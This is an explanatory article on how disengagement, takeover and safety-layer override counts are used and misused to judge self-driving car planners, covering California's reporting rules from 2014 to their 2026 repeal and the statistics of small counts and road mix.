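# Disengagement and Intervention Counts as Measures of How Well a Self-Driving Planner Drives

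## What a planner is, who overrides it, and how overrides are counted

The planner of a self-driving car is the part of the system that uses sensor data to decide where the car goes and how fast. A person in the driver's seat, a remote operator, or safety software in the car can usually replace the planner's commands, and each replacement is an override. Crashes are rare and overrides are much more common, so companies, regulators and journalists have used the number of overrides as an early sign of how well a planner drives, with fewer considered better. From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements, the best-known kind of override. Engineers who train planners by machine learning also count how often the safety software overrides the planner.

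### The chain behind a command

The planner is near the end of a series of stages, which Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) describe in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Localization works out where the car is. Perception finds the objects around it, and prediction estimates how they will move. Planning picks a collision-free and lawful path, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. A person who grabs the wheel overrides the planner's command, but the mistake that led to the command may have occurred in an earlier stage.

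In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich report driving a Volkswagen Multivan with open-source driving software for 236 km in ordinary traffic and tracing each of 30 disengagements to a cause. In one, the perception system lost track of a bus ahead, so the planner received a clear lane as input and began to accelerate towards the bus. In another, the car's estimate of its position drifted by about two metres on a highway. Twice, the link between the computer and the vehicle dropped during a steering manoeuvre. An expert who reviewed the recordings attributed 8 of the 30 disengagements, a little over a quarter, to planning, 12 to perception, 3 to hardware and 1 to localization. In the remaining 6, the expert judged that the safety driver had stepped in although the car was driving safely and legally.

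The share is similar in the California reports, which cover far more disengagements. Khan and colleagues sorted the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023. They attributed about 24 percent of those with a known cause to prediction, 21 percent to planning, 17 percent each to perception and to system faults, 11 percent to control and 9 percent to localization. Many systems predict and plan in a single step, and counting prediction as part of the planner would raise the planner's share to about 45 percent. These figures are rough. The companies wrote the descriptions, mostly in stock phrases, and planning's share of all reports fell from 30 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023 as some companies left, others joined and the rest changed their software, routes or wording.

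In newer cars the stages can be hard to tell apart. NVIDIA describes its driving software as an end-to-end AI stack, meaning that one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. "Planner" then has to mean the whole model, and an engineer who wants to know whether it missed the van or misjudged the gap has no clear boundary between perception and planning to inspect.

### Who does the overriding

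The safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car, watches the road and the system, and must be able to take over at once. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 testing rules, *Order to Adopt*, define the role in much the same way. Companies have told these drivers to step in whenever they have any doubt, according to Khan and colleagues, so many takeovers are precautionary.

Remote operators either drive the car or advise it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard from which California takes much of its vocabulary, distinguishes remote driving, in which a person brakes and steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the car drives itself. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, relies on assistance. Waymo's *Advice,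 not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars. They answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously, and the cars' software can reject their suggestions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can also move a stopped vehicle. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

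Whether advice amounts to an override is debatable. A suggestion that the software can reject does not by itself replace the software's decision. But the software sometimes accepts bad suggestions. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after the car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant.

The safety layer is software beneath the planner that checks each command and replaces those that break a fixed safety condition. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. A monitor scores how far a proposed command is from danger, and a fallback controller provides a safe alternative, which replaces the planner's command unless the score is above a minimum. Commercial cars use similar designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably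 safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the learned model's trajectories, and NVIDIA runs a hand-engineered safety stack in parallel with its learned one.

### One stopped van, several logs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and a van is standing in its lane 70 metres ahead. The planner brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 196/6, or about 33 metres. To stop 5 metres short of the van, the planner will start braking about 38 metres from it.

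The car is 42 metres and three seconds from the van and has not slowed. The safety driver, who can see the van but not what the car plans to do, presses the brake, which ends automated mode. Under California's former rule, the company would report this in its annual report as a disengagement initiated by the test driver. The company may well also keep its own, more detailed record. In *Developing IncidentUIdroid*, Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang (2020) describe a tablet application they built for Nvidia's test cars. It gave the co-pilot a survey to fill in after every disengagement and after any manoeuvre the co-pilot flagged as uncomfortable.

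Now suppose the driver sits still and the planner, through some error, never brakes. The safety layer has a fixed rule that the car must always be able to stop 5 metres short of an obstacle by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At this speed that takes 196/12 + 5, or about 21 metres. When the gap shrinks to 21 metres, the layer discards the planner's command and brakes hard, and 2.3 seconds later the car is standing 5 metres from the van. (This assumes that the layer can detect the van. If it depends on the same faulty perception as the planner, it may do nothing.) The software logs the event, but there is no disengagement to report because automated mode never ended. Similarly, for cars that do all of their own driving, SAE International's standard treats crash avoidance as part of the driving system, not as an interruption of it.

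A remote assistant has no role in those few seconds because nobody at a remote desk is watching. The assistant steps in if the planner brakes as designed, stops behind the van and then stays there. Seegert and colleagues saw this happen six times behind vehicles standing in the lane, because their planner could not tell a parked vehicle from a queue at a traffic light. Over the whole test, a remote operator resolved five such deadlocks. A remote operator who drives the car around the van has taken over, and California's old form had an entry for that. If the operator only approves a path around the van, the event is recorded in the company's remote-assistance log, which outsiders cannot read. In 2026, Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

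The system can also end automated mode itself. If a camera fails when the vehicle is 60 metres from the van and the software hands control back to the driver, nobody has overruled the planner.

### What each word covers

A takeover is an override by a human, in the car or remote. An activation is an override by the safety layer. A disengagement is the end of automated mode, whether a takeover or the system itself causes it. These categories only partly overlap. The camera failure is a disengagement that involves no takeover. The hard braking at 21 metres is an override, but it would not appear in California's reports because automated mode stayed on.

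The California DMV's old form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, had a column for who started each event: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. By Khan and colleagues' count, humans started about 86 percent of the events across 2022 and 2023. Seegert and colleagues count only unplanned events in which a person takes control, whereas the former California rule, as the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes it, covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine ones. Rates from the Munich test and from California reports therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

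Reporting duties also depend on the SAE level of automation, a scale from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system can bring itself to a safe stop without help, within set operating conditions. Level 5 removes those limits. California's testing rules cover only Levels 3 to 5, so they don't apply when an ordinary owner corrects Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which The Robot Report classed as Level 2 in its coverage of the 2020 reports. The level describes the role the manufacturer designed for the human, not how well the car drives.

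### The basic rates

A count of overrides means little without the exposure, which is the amount and kind of driving the count covers. For n overrides in a distance D and a driving time T, the two usual rates are n/D and n/T. Seegert and colleagues recorded 30 disengagements in 236 km and 378 minutes, which gives 0.127 per kilometre and 4.76 per hour. The hourly rate is the per-kilometre rate multiplied by the average speed, here about 37 km/h, so a car driven mostly on motorways can have a low rate per kilometre but an ordinary rate per hour.

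Press coverage tends to use the inverse, miles per override, or D/n. For the Munich car that is about 4.9 miles. This measure is easy to picture, but it is undefined when n is zero, and it exaggerates differences among good performers. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 miles per override removes one override in every 20,000 miles, while going from 5 to 10 miles removes 2,000 over the same distance.

For safety layers, engineers often use the share of decisions overridden, which is the number of commands the layer changes divided by the number the planner issues. This measure weights an event by how long it lasts. If the planner issues ten commands a second, the hard stop behind the van replaces about 23 commands, or 0.06 percent of the 36,000 issued in an hour. Twenty-three separate single-command corrections in that hour would give the same share, but n would be 23 instead of 1. "Activation rate"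 can refer to either measure, so a figure without its denominator is nearly useless.

Every override involves an overseer, but none of these formulas has a term for one. The trigger is the condition that makes a person or safety layer step in, and the margin is the distance, in metres or seconds, between the car's state and that trigger. The safety driver in the example had a trigger at 42 metres, and the planner was going to brake at 38. A calmer driver with a trigger at 30 metres would have let the same planner stop for the van, and the count would have been zero. The safety layer, set at 21 metres, would have recorded no override for this planner or for a much rougher one that braked hard at 25 metres. Because the count can change with the overseer alone and can miss a large difference between planners, it is unclear how much it shows about the planner.

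## The California disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

California's disengagement reports are the longest public record of override counts for self-driving cars, and journalists regularly used them to rank the companies that filed them. Whether the reports could support such a ranking depends on what California required companies to report.

### The former rule

From 2014, California required every manufacturer with a permit to test on public roads to keep data on its disengagements, whether or not its cars carried a safety driver. "Manufacturer" includes a software company that installs its driving system in another firm's vehicle. Each company sent the state one report a year, due on 1 January and covering the twelve months to 30 November.

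The old definition of a disengagement appears in the California DMV's *Express Terms*, the rule text that the department marked up in January 2026 while preparing the repeal. A disengagement was a deactivation of automated mode when a failure in the technology was detected, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For driverless cars, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Companies therefore did not have to report routine takeovers, such as a driver taking the wheel to park for lunch.

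The definition contained no test for whether safe operation "required" a takeover. The safety driver who braked 42 metres from the stopped van did not know that the planner was going to brake at 38 metres, so the takeover was required given what the driver could see, but unnecessary in hindsight. Each company applied its own standard, and Apple changed its practice partway through its testing.

Each entry gave the kind of road (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility), whether the car had a driver, who ended automated mode, and a plain-language description of the cause. The company also listed each car's monthly miles in automated mode. It did not have to split those miles by kind of road, so a reader could count a company's freeway disengagements but not calculate its rate per freeway mile. The rule also did not require the company to report the car's speed,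 its distance from the nearest hazard or its software version.

The reports left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), companies did not have to report driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or any testing of systems below SAE Level 3. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) adds another exclusion, driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. This exclusion mattered more as the industry matured. Waymo's driverless taxi service runs under a deployment permit, so the reports omitted its service miles and anything that went wrong during them. The miles they did count came from testing, which tends to involve newer software and less familiar streets.

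### The yearly figures

Waymo reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, or about one every 11,000 miles, and 0.076 for 2019. Also for 2019, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, reported 0.082, and Aurora, which now develops self-driving trucks, reported 10.6.

In these figures, the disengagement rates of Waymo and Cruise differ by only six per million miles, while Aurora's rate is about 140 times Waymo's. Aurora's higher rate could be due to a worse planner, more cautious drivers, harder roads or a broader reading of "required", and the rates alone don't show which.

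The amount of testing also varied widely. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the 2023 reporting period. The California DMV counted 4,498,066 in the 2024 period, of which 3,945,171 were with a safety driver and 552,895 without. Twenty permit holders did no public-road testing that year, and nine companies that filed reports had stopped testing and left the programme. In February 2026, the DMV announced that the total for the 2025 period was back above 9 million. A statewide rate for these years would combine different companies in different proportions each year, so it could fall simply because a company with a high rate had stopped testing.

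With its last two annual releases, the department warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis" across companies and described them as a source of insight into each permit holder's operations. Comparing a company with itself over time is sounder, but it still assumes that the company's roads, drivers and reporting habits have stayed the same.

### What the companies objected to

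In his January 2020 essay *The Disengagement Myth*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt rejected the idea that disengagements show whether a self-driving car is ready for commercial service. Companies objected in more detail in 2025, when the state proposed to expand the reports. The California DMV summarises their comments in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

Aurora complained that the proposed definitions were too broad and some of the triggers subjective. It expected companies to report inconsistently and the public to misread the results. It asked for objective measures, published with context and figures for human drivers. Nuro, a developer of driverless vehicles, argued that disengagements were an unreliable measure of safety and that reports of routine ones would give the department too much low-value data. It preferred reports on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck. Kodiak, a self-driving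 truck company, also called disengagements unreliable and wanted the state to use federal crash reports.

Waymo wanted the state to stop requiring disengagement reports for cars with safety drivers once a company's programme was mature. It proposed that these companies instead compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, using crashes that deploy an airbag, cause an injury or lead to a police report.

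Self-interest explains only part of these companies' criticism of the measure. They had an interest in reporting less, and Waymo estimated that complying with the whole 2025 proposal would cost it tens of millions of dollars in the first two years. But Waymo and Cruise both had flattering figures in 2019, so criticizing the measure meant giving up some good publicity.

The California DMV rejected Waymo's crash proposal. The department argued that comparing crash rates is statistically meaningful only with a large fleet, so the proposal would favour big companies and be of little use for small or new ones. It also wanted information in close to real time. These are essentially the arguments for counting overrides. The state still wanted an early indicator, but no longer believed that override counts provided one.

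### From expansion to repeal

In April 2025 the department had been planning to collect more disengagement data. The draft in the marked-up California DMV text would have replaced the yearly report with a monthly one and widened the definition of a disengagement to include any deactivation that the test driver thought appropriate, any that kept the car within its approved operating conditions, and any manoeuvre in which the system brought itself to a safe stop. For driverless cars, it would also have counted a remote worker's intervention even when the car had not requested help.

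The draft would also have required companies to report the location coordinates, the software version and a primary cause, which they would have chosen themselves from a fixed list. The list had separate entries for localization and mapping, perception, prediction and motion planning, so it would have been much more useful for judging planners than the stock phrases that Khan and colleagues had to sort.

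The proposal drew 80 written comments, and 30 people spoke at a hearing in San Francisco in June 2025. Companies, city agencies, unions and road-safety groups took part. The department attributes the case against disengagement reports to the industry, which it says collectively opposed expanding them. After the hearing, the department revised the text twice, and the final version dropped the disengagement report. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules were approved on 28 April 2026, a year and three days after the draft appeared.

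In explaining the repeal, the California DMV said that reports of disengagements, stuck vehicles and system failures overlapped, because all three describe cases in which the system stops driving. Companies argued that disengagements have the weakest connection with safety of the three, because drivers often disengage at their own discretion or for routine operational reasons, particularly during testing with a safety driver. The department agreed and concluded that disengagements were no longer the most meaningful measure of safety performance. Its explanation relies on the industry's comments and includes no statistical test of the reports against crashes or any other outcome.

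### Did the old rule cover every deactivation?

The former rule covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, but the California DMV's explanation says it covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". That description is much closer to the April 2025 draft, which included any deactivation the driver thought appropriate. The marked-up text shows both versions together, and the department probably confused them.

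The California DMV's public descriptions of the reports had also been getting looser. In January 2025 it said the reports covered takeovers due to "technology failures or safety concerns", and in February 2026 it changed the wording to "technology failures or other concerns".

The department's description may be a fair account of what companies actually sent in, given how many takeovers were precautionary. But if so, the noise came from a vague word that companies read in different ways, and the department could have defined the word. A company could lawfully leave out routine takeovers, so a low count in the old data does not mean that its drivers rarely touched the wheel. The old California definition was also closer to the unplanned takeovers that Seegert and colleagues counted in Munich than the department's description suggests.

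### The replacement measures

The state now collects six kinds of data, several of which also cover commercial service. The table sets them beside the old measure.

| Measure | What counts | Driving covered | What the company judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements (repealed) | Automated mode ends after a failure, or because safety requires it | Testing | Whether safety required it |
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents reliable driving | Testing with a safety driver; deployed Level 3 cars | Whether there was a malfunction, and its cause |
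| Immobilised vehicles | A driverless car stops and needs a person's intervention | Driverless testing; deployed Level 4 and 5 cars | Whether the stop needed intervention |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s | Testing, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Little; the car measures it |
| Miles driven | Miles in automated mode for testing; miles on public roads for deployment | Testing and deployment | Little |
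| Crashes | Crashes in California that fall under the federal reporting order | Testing and deployment | Little beyond the federal criteria |
| Police notices | An officer records an alleged traffic violation | Testing and deployment | Nothing; the officer decides |

Companies report most of the test data monthly and the deployment data quarterly. For crashes, they send the state the same report that they file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. If that agency drops its reporting order, California will keep the June 2025 version in force. Starting in July 2026, a police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must pass to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority.

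Hard braking is the measure most closely related to the planner's decisions. A car braking at a steady 5 m/s² takes 0.6 seconds to lose the required 3 m/s. At 6 m/s², it takes half a second. Harder braking takes less time, but must still last half a second to count. Waymo asked the state to raise the threshold to 8 m/s², with a speed drop of 7 mph within one second, and estimated that this and the 35 mph limit would together cut the number of reports by more than 98 percent. The California DMV refused, saying the change would exclude a significant number of safety-relevant conflicts.

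When the safety driver in the stopped-van example brakes at 42 metres, the old rule requires a disengagement report if the company thinks safety required the braking. The new rules probably require no report, because no part has failed and the human did the braking. If the driver does nothing and the safety layer stops the car at 6 m/s², the old rule requires no report, but the new rules require a hard-braking report, provided the speed limit is at least 35 mph. Under Waymo's threshold they would not. So California now records some safety-layer activations that it used to miss, although the report has no field to show whether the planner or the safety layer ordered the braking.

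A hard-braking report also includes the type of object the system reacted to, if it recognised one, the distance to it and the closing speed. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time left before impact if the closing speed stays constant. For the safety layer's stop, that is 21 metres divided by 14 metres per second, or 1.5 seconds. The disengagement reports had nothing comparable, so this is the first measure in California's routine data of how close the car came to a collision.

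The measure also has gaps. It applies only to testing, so the routine reports omit hard braking by commercial driverless fleets. A safety driver who brakes early can keep an event below the threshold. Volkswagen asked how companies should measure braking when both the system and a human are involved, and the department answered by restating the thresholds.

The denominator can also distort hard-braking rates, because companies count hard braking only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more but report their miles on all public roads together. Suppose two companies each brake hard once per 1,000 miles on the faster roads. If one does 80 percent of its driving there and the other 20 percent, the rates calculated from their published figures will be 0.8 and 0.2 per 1,000 miles, and the second company will look four times better even though it drives no better.

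### What companies still decide

The closest replacement for the disengagement is the system failure, and what counts as one depends heavily on the company's judgement. The California DMV's rule text defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A takeover counts only if the test driver was responding to such a failure.

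A planner may pull out into a gap that is too small while every sensor and computer works as designed. On a narrow reading of the definition, this is a poor decision rather than a malfunction, so the company does not have to report it when the driver takes over. A broader reading could count it, because the definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the causes a company can list include weather and the actions of other road users, which are not equipment failures. Two companies could classify the same bad merge differently, and each would have an argument for its choice.

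The new measure should remove many unnecessary takeovers from the data, as the department intended, but it may also remove those most informative about the planner, in which everything worked and the car still chose badly. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to judge planners. A company is not allowed to leave out a failure because a simulation predicts a harmless outcome, but the company itself decides whether a failure occurred. It has a reason to interpret "failure" narrowly, since an application for a first commercial permit must include the past year's system failures. Companies also have to report only a broad cause, such as the type of software issue, with a plain-language description. The form no longer has the draft's separate category for motion planning.

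Reports of stuck vehicles leave less room for interpretation, but still some. The California DMV's summary limits these reports to driverless cars that need human or remote intervention, and it defines manual intervention as driving by a person at the scene or by a remote driver. The form lists remote assistance as something the company may have tried beforehand. If a remote assistant approves a path around a van and the car drives off by itself, the company may well conclude that it has nothing to report. The reports do cover how long a car was stuck and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks, which matters to a city even when the planner has avoided a crash.

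Companies had to start reporting system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles during testing 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August 2026 if counted from the day of approval. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so almost nine months of testing appear to have neither the old count nor most of the new ones. The testing rules set deadlines for companies to file reports but none for the department to publish them. Companies can also redact what they consider confidential from the version open to public request, if they justify it.

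## How road difficulty, sampling and small numbers change the rate

California did not require companies to split their miles by type of road, so a rate calculated from their reports averages easy and hard roads together. Ranking two planners by that rate can put the worse one first.

### Two planners on different roads

Suppose planner A needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 miles on the freeway. Planner B goes twice as far between takeovers on both, at 2,000 and 40,000 miles. A does 90 percent of its driving on freeways, and B does 90 percent of its driving in the city.

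If w is the share of miles on one kind of road and r is the takeover rate there, the overall rate is the sum of w × r over all kinds of road:

- Planner A: 0.1/1,000 + 0.9/20,000 = 0.000145 takeovers per mile, or one every 6,900 miles
- Planner B: 0.9/2,000 + 0.1/40,000 = 0.000453 takeovers per mile, or one every 2,200 miles

A looks about three times as good as B, although B is better on every road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A company could cause it by deliberately choosing easy miles, but it can also arise unintentionally. For example, a developer of self-driving trucks will log mostly freeway miles because that is where trucks go.

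The weighted sum has to use takeovers per mile. Averaging A's miles per takeover (1,000 in the city and 20,000 on the freeway) with the same weights gives 18,100, which is far too high. In 10,000 miles, A needs one takeover on its 1,000 city miles and 0.45 on its 9,000 freeway miles, so city driving accounts for about 70 percent of the takeovers in a tenth of the miles.

### Comparing on the same mix of roads

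The fix is to calculate a separate rate for each kind of road and then average those rates using the same weights for both planners. With half the miles in the city and half on freeways, A needs a takeover every 1,900 miles and B every 3,800. B also goes twice as far between takeovers under any other mix, provided both planners are given the same one.

The choice of road mix can change which planner ranks higher when neither is better on every type of road. For example, a planner C might need a takeover every 1,500 city miles and every 10,000 freeway miles. On the half-and-half mix, C averages 2,600 miles per takeover, compared with 1,900 for A. On a mix with 90 percent freeway miles, A averages 6,900, compared with 6,400 for C. Both results are correct, but a taxi operator and a freight company should probably weight city and freeway miles differently.

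Weighting requires both the overrides and the miles for each kind of road. Paz, Lai and colleagues collected both for *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020). They fitted a mail-delivery vehicle at the University of California, San Diego, with a logger that recorded its position, its speed and when automated mode went on and off. They matched each position to a map with four classes of road: ordinary roads, freeways, private test roads, and "dynamic" roads such as alleys and walkways, which have no marked lanes. One of the vehicle's two routes was 22 percent dynamic road and the other 58 percent.

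Even a large shift in where disengagements happen is hard to interpret without the miles driven on each type of road. Khan and colleagues found that streets accounted for about 60 percent of California's disengagements in 2022 and 24 percent in 2023. The planners may have improved on streets, or the companies may have driven less on them. California also added road categories to the reporting form in 2023, which may explain some of the change.

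The overrides and the miles also have to come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, based on 23.4 million test miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. But its longer list of incidents includes the 2016 Tesla and 2018 Uber deaths, which happened in Florida and Arizona. If the later incidents also come from outside California's test programme, the rate includes incidents from driving whose miles were not counted.

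Splitting the data also leaves fewer events in each part. In 100,000 miles, planner B would drive 10,000 freeway miles and need an average of 0.25 takeovers on them. Its most likely freeway count is zero, which would do very little to distinguish a true rate of one per 40,000 miles from one per 5,000.

### How much nine takeovers can tell

The Poisson distribution describes how counts vary by chance when events happen independently and at a constant rate. If the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly n events is e^(−μ) μ^n / n!.

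Suppose a car needs nine takeovers in 90,000 miles, or one every 10,000. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of takeovers over that distance runs from about 4.1 to 17.1. If the expected number were 4.1, nine or more takeovers would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 17.1, nine or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing 90,000 miles by those limits gives a range from one takeover every 5,300 miles to one every 21,900.

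If the same car needs nine takeovers in one 90,000-mile period and five in the next, its miles per takeover rise from 10,000 to 18,000, an 80 percent increase. Even if the underlying takeover rate had stayed the same, chance would split 14 takeovers at least this unevenly between the two periods about 42 percent of the time.

If a car drives N miles without a takeover, the 95 percent upper bound on its true takeover rate is about 3/N. At a true rate of r per mile, the chance of no takeovers in N miles is e^(−rN), and setting this to 5 percent gives r = 2.996/N. After 30,000 miles without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one every 10,000 miles. Ladkin (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, made this kind of argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century before the calculations for self-driving cars.

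The Munich test by Seegert and colleagues had 30 disengagements in 236 km. The interval for that rate is one every 5.5 to 11.7 km, which is precise enough to describe the whole system roughly. For the eight disengagements that the expert attributed to planning, the interval is one every 15 to 68 km.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because overrides tend to come in clusters. The Munich car got stuck behind standing vehicles six times because of one weakness, so those events were hardly independent. The problem is larger in a fleet, where a bad software release affects every car at once.

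### Trends within four companies

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem of small numbers in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. They studied Waymo, Cruise and the robotaxi developers Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019, the first two years for which the state's data gave the exact date of each disengagement.

Hong and colleagues modeled the expected number of disengagements for a car on a given day as the miles it drives that day multiplied by the company's underlying rate on that date. The companies reported only monthly miles, so Hong and colleagues spread each month's miles evenly over its days. They fitted several standard curves from software reliability, and a more flexible one, to see how the rate changed. The table gives the totals, the fitted trends and 95 percent Poisson intervals calculated from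 the totals.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles (interval) | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 (0.072–0.094) | About 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 (0.102–0.141) | About 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 (0.163–0.303) | About 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 (0.450–0.767) | Constant, about 0.6 |

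The difference between Waymo and Cruise is unlikely to be due to chance, because their intervals do not overlap. It may well be due to the roads they drove on. Cruise tested in San Francisco and Zoox in the city's downtown, but the data did not include street type or speed, both of which Hong and colleagues would have liked to have.

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because its starting rate of 10 is extremely uncertain. For roughly the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove very little. However, Hong and colleagues tested whether some cars in each fleet had more disengagements than their mileage would predict, and found no sign of it. This supports treating a fleet as one system, at least for these companies.

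Extrapolating such curves is risky. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight software-reliability models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. Each model predicted the median distance to the next disengagement from the distances between earlier ones. Some models consistently predicted longer distances than others from the same data.

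### Trends across the whole state

Studies that pool many companies also report improvement, but their totals depend heavily on a few firms. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, analysed about 39,000 disengagements and 14 million miles, mostly from 2019 to 2022. They found that disengagements per mile fell, and suggested that the technology had improved and operators trusted it more. Growing trust would lower the rate even if the planner had not changed.

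Based on their yearly totals, the rate fell from 6.4 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2019 to 3.5 in 2020 and 1.2 in 2021, then rose to 1.6 in 2022. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 61 percent of the events in Kohanpour and colleagues' data, and Apple alone filed 73 percent of the 2022 reports that Khan and colleagues examined.

Skokan and Mareček (2025), in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, make the strongest claim for the pooled data. Their data covered twelve companies from 2015 to 2022, with 15.2 million km of driving and 100,018 disengagements. In their linear fit, distance per disengagement rose by about 1,100 km a year. They argue that inconsistent reporting and yearly variation cannot fully explain the increase.

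Their data make that argument hard to accept. Apple produced 83,423 of the disengagements, and the sample omits Cruise and Zoox. Skokan and Mareček acknowledge that they don't know how each company's reporting policy developed, so it is hard to rule out reporting as an explanation. They also give Waymo's 2018 rate as 0.12 per 1,000 km, or 0.19 per 1,000 miles, about twice the rate Waymo published. They report a decline to 0.04 per 1,000 km in 2022, which would be much smaller if measured from Waymo's own 2018 figure.

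Their analysis of causes also has too few data points. They report that a sixth-degree polynomial perfectly fits Waymo's perception-related disengagements, but a curve of that degree can pass through any seven yearly points, whatever the planner did, so the perfect fit means nothing. In the published peer review, they agreed that road type, weather and traffic could matter, but replied that the reports omit these factors and that seven data points could not support many more variables.

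### What the reports reveal about causes

Early research on the causes of disengagements relied on fragmented records. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, compiled the disengagement reports from 2014 to 2017, examined how often disengagements happened, the average mileage before one and what triggered them, and criticised the state's rules. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites their average of one accident per 178 disengagements, but that ratio depends on how freely companies disengage as well as how often their cars crash.

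*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) covers 159,840 disengagements over 3.67 million miles up to November 2018, but only 5,731 were usable in its main analysis. According to Khan and colleagues, about 147,000 of the rest came from two companies that described every human takeover only as "operator takeover". Boggs and colleagues also dropped planned tests and events with no identifiable cause. They attributed 35 percent of the remaining disengagements to planning, 26 percent to hardware or software, 21 percent to perception, 12 percent to the environment or other road users, and 7 percent to control.

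Kohanpour and colleagues attribute only 17 percent to planning, but they count operator takeovers as a separate category, which makes up 39 percent of their total. Excluding that category raises planning's share to 28 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies therefore comes from how they handle unexplained takeovers.

Boggs and colleagues also used a statistical model to examine whether the system or the human started each disengagement. The system was less likely to have started those on streets than those on freeways. The system's share also depends on how often the driver takes over, so this result doesn't support Ward's reading that automated systems disengage less on streets. If a system hands back control five times on both a street and a freeway, but the driver takes over 45 times on the street and five times on the freeway, the system's share is 10 percent on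 the street and 50 percent on the freeway, even though it handed back control equally often on both and the street had five times as many disengagements in total.

The share of disengagements that humans start is more consistent. It was 75 percent in Boggs and colleagues' subset and 77 percent in Kohanpour and colleagues' data. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, found more than 80 percent in 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020, after removing very short descriptions and those from Apple and Uber. They attributed more than 75 percent of disengagements to errors in the driving system, so the disengagements that humans started often involved a fault that the company acknowledged.

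Large samples can make findings about causes look firmer than they are. Ward found only 312 distinct descriptions in 6,584 reports for 2023, an average of about 21 reports per description. A computer can sort these descriptions very consistently, but when a company pastes the same sentence into a thousand reports, the last 999 add little evidence about causes because the company chose the wording only once.

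### Figures from owners, testers and developers

California required every permit holder to file disengagement reports, but figures for supervised systems in customers' cars usually come from people or companies who choose what to record. Some Tesla owners, for example, log their drives with the company's supervised system and combine the results online as miles per disengagement. Their logs cover everyday driving in more places than a small test team could.

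Owners may be more likely to log some drives than others, which can skew the website's figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners make 1,000 drives of 20 miles each and take over once on each of 100 drives. The true figure is 200 miles per takeover. If they log every drive with a takeover but only a third of the uneventful ones, the website will show 80 miles per takeover. If they log every uneventful drive but only half of those with a takeover, it will show 380 miles.

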